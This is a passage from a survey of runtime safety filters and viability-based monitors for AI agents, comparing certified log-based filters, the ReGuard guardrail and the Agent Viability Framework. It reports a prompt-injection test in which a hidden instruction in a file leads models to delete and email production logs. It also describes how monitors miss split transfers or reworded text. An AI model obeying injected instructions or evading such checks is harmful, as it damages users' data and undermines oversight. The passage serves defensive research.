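where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, h is 0 and may not fall at all, which is the tangency condition again. The filter replaces a forbidden action with the closest one that meets the condition. For systems that move in steps, the condition becomes

h(next state) ≥ β(h(current state))

where β is another increasing function with β(0) = 0.

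For the robot, h can be its spare charge, which is its battery level minus its distance from the charger. If β(h) is h/2, each move may use up at most half of the spare charge. The robot has 6 units to spare at the charger, 4 at position 1 and 2 at position 2. The next step out would leave none, so the filter blocks it, even though the robot could still return to the charger from position 3. This shortens the robot's range but keeps it from using up its last spare unit.

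Engineers have no general recipe for finding barrier functions, and the ones they find often cover only part of the kernel. *Physical AI* (2026) lists three practical requirements for a filter: up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds, corrections the system can carry out, and a fallback for when the calculation fails.

### Supplying the missing parts for software

When a language model commands a robot, a filter can still use the robot's equations of motion. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes barrier-function filters that adjust the model's commands before the robot carries them out. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes extending such filters to conversation. In its example, an AI changes its advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl before the user can pick an unsafe one.

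The designer of a software agent has to supply a state, its dynamics, a failure set and a safe fallback. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) estimates the dynamics from logs. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) trains a guardrail in simulators. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) tracks statistics of an agent's behaviour.

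| Part | Baheri and Wei | Pandya and colleagues | Marín and Chaudhary |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | A few yes-or-no facts | A model's encoding of the text so far | Statistics of recent behaviour |
| Dynamics | Estimated from logs | Learned through practice in a simulator | Not specified |
| Failure set | Listed irreversible harms | Outcomes with a negative safety margin | Limits on drift, bias and instability |
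| Fallback | Stop and hand over to a person | A learned recovery policy | Tighter limits, then stop |

### A certificate from ordinary logs

An agent's full state is its transcript, which keeps growing. Baheri and Wei replace it with a short list of yes-or-no facts that engineers choose, such as whether the agent can write files and whether it is in a protected directory. Ten facts give at most 1,024 states. The actions are types of tool call, and one of them, HALT, hands control to a person and ends the task.

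The method rests on four assumptions:

- The current facts and the chosen action contain everything in the transcript that helps to predict the next facts. This is the Markov assumption.
- Unsafe states are absorbing, so nothing can undo a harmful call.
- HALT is safe from every state that is not already unsafe.
- The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever model issued it.

HALT eliminates doomed states, just as the off switch did for the robot when switching off was acceptable. The remaining problem is deciding which actions to permit, since the agent might not choose to stop.

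The filter lists the permitted actions for each state and always includes HALT. Let Wₙ(s) be the highest chance of harm within n steps that any agent behind the filter could cause from state s. W₀ is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. If the transition probabilities were known, the rest would follow from

Wₙ₊₁(s) = maximum over permitted actions of the expected value of Wₙ(s′)

with W staying at 1 in unsafe states and at 0 after HALT. The recursion for the stochastic viability kernel assumes that the agent chooses the best action for survival. This one assumes the worst permitted action, so the result also covers an agent that an attacker has hijacked.

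In practice, the probabilities have to come from logs. For each combination of state and action, engineers list the possible next states, and the logs show how often each one followed. The true probabilities may differ from these frequencies, so Baheri and Wei consider every set of probabilities whose total absolute difference from the frequencies is at most

r = √[(2/m) × ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)]

Here m is the number of observations, k is the number of possible next states, R is the number of state-action pairs with uncertain outcomes, and δ is the accepted chance that at least one of these confidence sets excludes the true probabilities. With 4,000 observations, two possible outcomes, 96 pairs and δ at 0.05, r is about 0.064. An outcome that followed 12 per cent of the time in the logs might have a true probability of up to about 15.2 per cent.

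The final recursion takes the worst case over these probabilities as well as over actions:

Wₙ₊₁(s) = maximum over permitted actions and possible probabilities of the expected value of Wₙ(s′)

If the logs contain too few observations of a pair, the calculation treats its worst listed outcome as certain. The filter can therefore block a hazard that never appears in the logs, if the engineers listed it as possible. The engineers must also fix m before looking at the data and discard any observations beyond that number, because the logged agent's earlier results influenced what it tried next.

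An algorithm builds the filter by first permitting every action in every state. It then forbids one action in one state at a time until the calculated risk is within the limit, giving priority to prohibitions that interfere little with the task and leave the goal reachable. It can always meet the limit, because a filter that permits only HALT has zero risk. With confidence 1 − δ, the calculated risk is an upper bound for every agent that uses the finished filter, so a developer can replace the model without repeating the calculation.

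### Tests on a grid and in a file system

Baheri and Wei first used a seven-by-seven grid for which they knew the true probabilities. The agent had to travel between opposite corners around a block of nine unsafe cells, and each move had a 16 per cent chance of slipping. They set a risk limit of 10 per cent over 16 steps. Using 12,000 logged episodes, the method certified a risk of at most 7.2 per cent, while the true worst-case risk was 0.9 per cent. In 200 further datasets, the true risk never exceeded the certified bound or the limit. However, the filter was restrictive, forbidding about half of all state-action pairs.

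The second environment was a simulated file system. The state recorded whether the agent was in the protected directory, could write files, had confirmation for a change, and had already issued a destructive call. The agent's task was to get confirmation and then change a file in the protected directory. It could do harm by gaining write access in that directory before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending a message. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that never took either harmful sequence of actions.

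Baheri and Wei built five filters from these logs. A competent agent succeeded 99 per cent of the time behind each of them, but they differed greatly against an agent that was trying to do harm:

| How the filter uses the logs | State-action pairs forbidden | Harm by a hostile agent |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the logged frequencies as exact | 0% | 100% |
| Certifies only the agent that produced the logs | 0% | 100% |
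| Forbids any pair seen fewer than 10 times | 80.2% | 0% |
| Uses Bayesian estimates | 8.3% | 0% |
| Uses the worst case within the confidence sets | 4.2% | 0% |

They then put language models behind the last of these filters without rebuilding it. The seven controllers were the scripted agent and three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024, with each size run at two randomness settings. Each controller ran 150 episodes, and in 39 of them the first file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. If the filter blocked a call, the model could try again, but a fourth block in a row ended the episode.

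| Controller, least random setting | Unsafe, no filter | Unsafe, with filter | Success, no filter | Success, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

None of the seven controllers caused harm in the 1,050 episodes run with the filter. The 7B model was unsafe only when attacked, and the attack worked in 31 of 39 cases without the filter. When the filter was on, it blocked only the 39 deletions that the hidden instruction called for.

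The filter made the 3B model more successful. Without the filter, the model had been gaining write access before getting confirmation. When the filter blocked that call, the model often went back to get confirmation. The 1.5B model kept making the same forbidden call until the episode ended, so the filter made it safe but no more useful.

### What the certificate depends on

Baheri and Wei obtained these results in a small environment they built themselves, using models that are small and old by late 2026. Zero failures in 1,050 episodes is compatible with an average failure rate of up to 0.29 per cent.

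The certificate covers every agent behind the filter, so a more capable model would not by itself invalidate it. But such a model might be better at finding effects that the engineers left out. Listing extra outcomes only makes the filter more cautious, whereas omitting a possible one breaks the guarantee. Engineers can list the effects of six simple tools, but a tool that runs any program the agent writes has too many to list.

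The Markov assumption is also hard to check. Baheri and Wei tested whether the previous state helped to predict the next one once the current state and action were known. They found no sign that it did in the 15 pairs they could test in the file system. When they removed the fact about confirmation, the test detected a problem in four of seven pairs. The test can therefore reveal some missing facts, but it cannot prove that none are missing.

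If the next-state probabilities vary by up to η with the earlier history, the certified risk over T steps can rise by up to Tη/2. For the 16-step grid, even an η of 0.01 could raise the risk by as much as 8 percentage points. The test could not have ruled out an effect that small, because chance alone could produce apparent differences of 0.17.

The safety of HALT is also an assumption. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases might leave neither usable, so some tasks need a fallback that continues to act.

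### Steering back instead of refusing

Stopping an AI agent can cause harm, as when an AI driver refuses to steer away from an obstacle and crashes. Pandya and colleagues therefore trained a guardrail, ReGuard, that can detect danger and choose an action to escape it. ReGuard is a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, and it reads the same text as the agent it protects.

During training, a simulator supplies a margin that measures the distance from failure. In driving, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge of the road, and in shopping, it is the budget minus the total cost of the cart. As in worst-case reachability, ReGuard learns to estimate the smallest margin that will occur after an action if the best available actions follow. A negative estimate means that the action leads to failure or to a state from which failure is unavoidable. The fallback is the action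 with the highest estimate.

In the driving task, a car moved at constant speed past two obstacles, and the system chose at each step whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. The table shows the results when each system chose every action.

| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with access to the true physical state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on another model's judgement of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
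| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard had trained on this course for 66 hours, while the GPT models had only a written description, so the comparison is weak evidence of their general ability. It does show that a small model can learn from text much of what a controller learns from exact positions.

Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to protect other language models, and compared it with a monitor they had trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. The monitor had the lowest failure rate because it ended the simulation when it detected danger, but it did not help more cars reach the goal. Adding a recovery policy made little difference, even one that reached the goal 81.9 per cent of the time on its own. The monitor predicted only one step ahead, so its warnings often came too late to prevent a crash. ReGuard intervened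 earlier and had the highest success rate.

ReGuard still overestimated its ability to recover. It identified as unsafe only 56 per cent of the proposed actions from which its recovery policy went on to fail.

The shopping agent could remove up to five items to get a cart below $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The original 1-billion-parameter model succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to tell reliably which system is better.

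In a third task, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. Its advice raised the driver's success rate from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. For a driver that followed only urgent-sounding advice, the rate rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent. Pandya and colleagues had told ReGuard which way the car should turn, so this task tested its persuasiveness more than its judgement of danger.

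ReGuard has no formal guarantee, and training it requires a simulator that reports failures reliably. It therefore suits tasks where stopping is dangerous and a good simulator exists. Baheri and Wei's filter is suited to tasks with few relevant facts, where stopping is safe.

### The Agent Viability Framework

Marín and Chaudhary use Aubin's vocabulary more directly. They are concerned that an agent can become unsafe gradually even if it has permission for every action it takes. Their Agent Viability Framework monitors how far the agent's behaviour has drifted from a reference, how unequally the monitoring system blocks requests from different groups, and how unstable its own adjustments have become. For each quantity, d is the fraction of the permitted range that remains. A weighted average gives the Viability Index:

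VI = 0.5 × d(drift) + 0.3 × d(bias) + 0.2 × d(instability)

Dividing the index by its recent rate of decline gives a forecast of the time left. A controller called the Autopilot can tighten the limits or stop the agent, but it cannot loosen the limits.

Marín and Chaudhary report no measured detection rates or false alarms. They work through two scenarios with assumed numbers and leave quantitative evaluation to later work. One can still check whether their quantities meet the definitions they borrow.

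The viability kernel depends on how each control changes the state, which the framework doesn't specify. Marín and Chaudhary prove that their kernel is not empty, but only by counting a stopped agent as viable. They call the theorem "deliberately weak" and do not claim that the agent can keep working within its limits.

Aubin's regulation map contains only controls that keep the system in the kernel. The Autopilot's version contains the current limits, all tighter limits and the stop command, whether or not they keep the system in the kernel. It therefore allows the limits to stay unchanged even when the agent is about to cross one. Tightening a limit can also cause a violation. If drift is 0.05, lowering its limit from 0.085 to 0.04 puts drift over the limit and changes d from 0.41 to −0.25.

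Aubin defines exit time as the longest time that a system can stay within its constraints under the best course of action. The framework's forecast instead extends the current trend, so it does not show whether the agent can still avoid failure.

The forecast can also be far too late, because healthy values for two quantities can hide a problem with the third. In one worked scenario, the index is 0.760 after 300 operations and the forecast is another 1,219 operations, but without intervention, bias would cross its limit after about 181 more. At operation 500, after that limit had been crossed, the index would still be about 0.63. Marín and Chaudhary call the forecast "conservative" because it is never earlier than the true exit, but a late warning is more dangerous than an early one.

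The paper acknowledges that the average hides single failures, and the framework also checks each limit separately. In the scenario, a separate target for differences between groups, rather than the index or the forecast, triggers the Autopilot. Monitoring each limit this way may be useful, but it doesn't yet use anything specific to viability theory.

### Work without an agreed state description

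In Marín and Chaudhary's other scenario, an attacker attempts five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each just below the $5,000 threshold for a second approval. The Viability Index stays at about 0.91 throughout. A separate rule written for this pattern blocks the fifth transfer. If nobody had anticipated the pattern, that transfer would have gone through too.

The main objection to viability methods for language-model agents is that computing a viability kernel requires a state and a failure set, and both are hard to define for these agents. An agent that manages somebody's correspondence or runs a software project can cause harm in more ways than anyone can list, and people may not agree on which facts describe its situation.

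*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) examines which rules a filter can enforce by checking an agent's irreversible tool calls before they run. For example, if an assistant has access to email and payments, the filter can reliably enforce a daily cap on transfers or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission, because software can check both from a record of past actions. A ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients is harder to enforce reliably, because a person or program has to judge whether a text contains personal data and will make mistakes.

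Ray proves that a filter can enforce a rule without ever interfering with compliant behaviour only if each violation can be recognized at a definite step from the available facts. Such a filter cannot enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the filter cannot determine whether a confirmation will follow, and it cannot reverse the payment later.

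A designer using a fallible judge has to trade missed violations against false alarms. Even at a low miss rate, misses add up over many attempts. Testing can put a limit on the miss rate, but Ray notes that the only filter to meet a strict limit may be one that blocks everything. The limit may also fail if an attacker rewords the text to mislead the judge. Tests run without a filter also don't show how blocking an action can change what the agent tries next, as it did with the 3B model.

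Adding more facts to the state helps only up to a point. Twenty yes-or-no facts give up to about a million states, and six actions in each would make more than six million state-action pairs. Most of these pairs would never appear in the logs, so Baheri and Wei's filter would treat them as maximally uncertain and block any that might cause harm. The same growth in the number of states makes kernels hard to compute for robots with many joints.

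ReGuard learns directly from text, so it doesn't need a list of facts, but its designers still had to define failure and build a simulator that could measure it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a robot filter that takes its constraints from written instructions while it runs. People can add constraints without retraining the filter, but they still have to identify which ones are needed.

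A filter could also stop or ask a mentor whenever a situation is unfamiliar. This works only if the state description captures what is unfamiliar about it. Suppose an agent has deleted thousands of old files that had backups and now proposes to delete one that has none. If the state description doesn't record whether a file has a backup, the filter can't distinguish this deletion from the earlier ones and will classify it as familiar.

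The objection therefore rules out a general guarantee for open-ended work, but not guarantees against particular harms. Engineers can still enforce a spending cap or protect a named database without describing everything else the agent does. They can also restrict the agent's tools until they can list the effects of each one. An agent that can only read, draft and request approval needs a much shorter list than one with an unrestricted command line, though it leaves more of the work to people.
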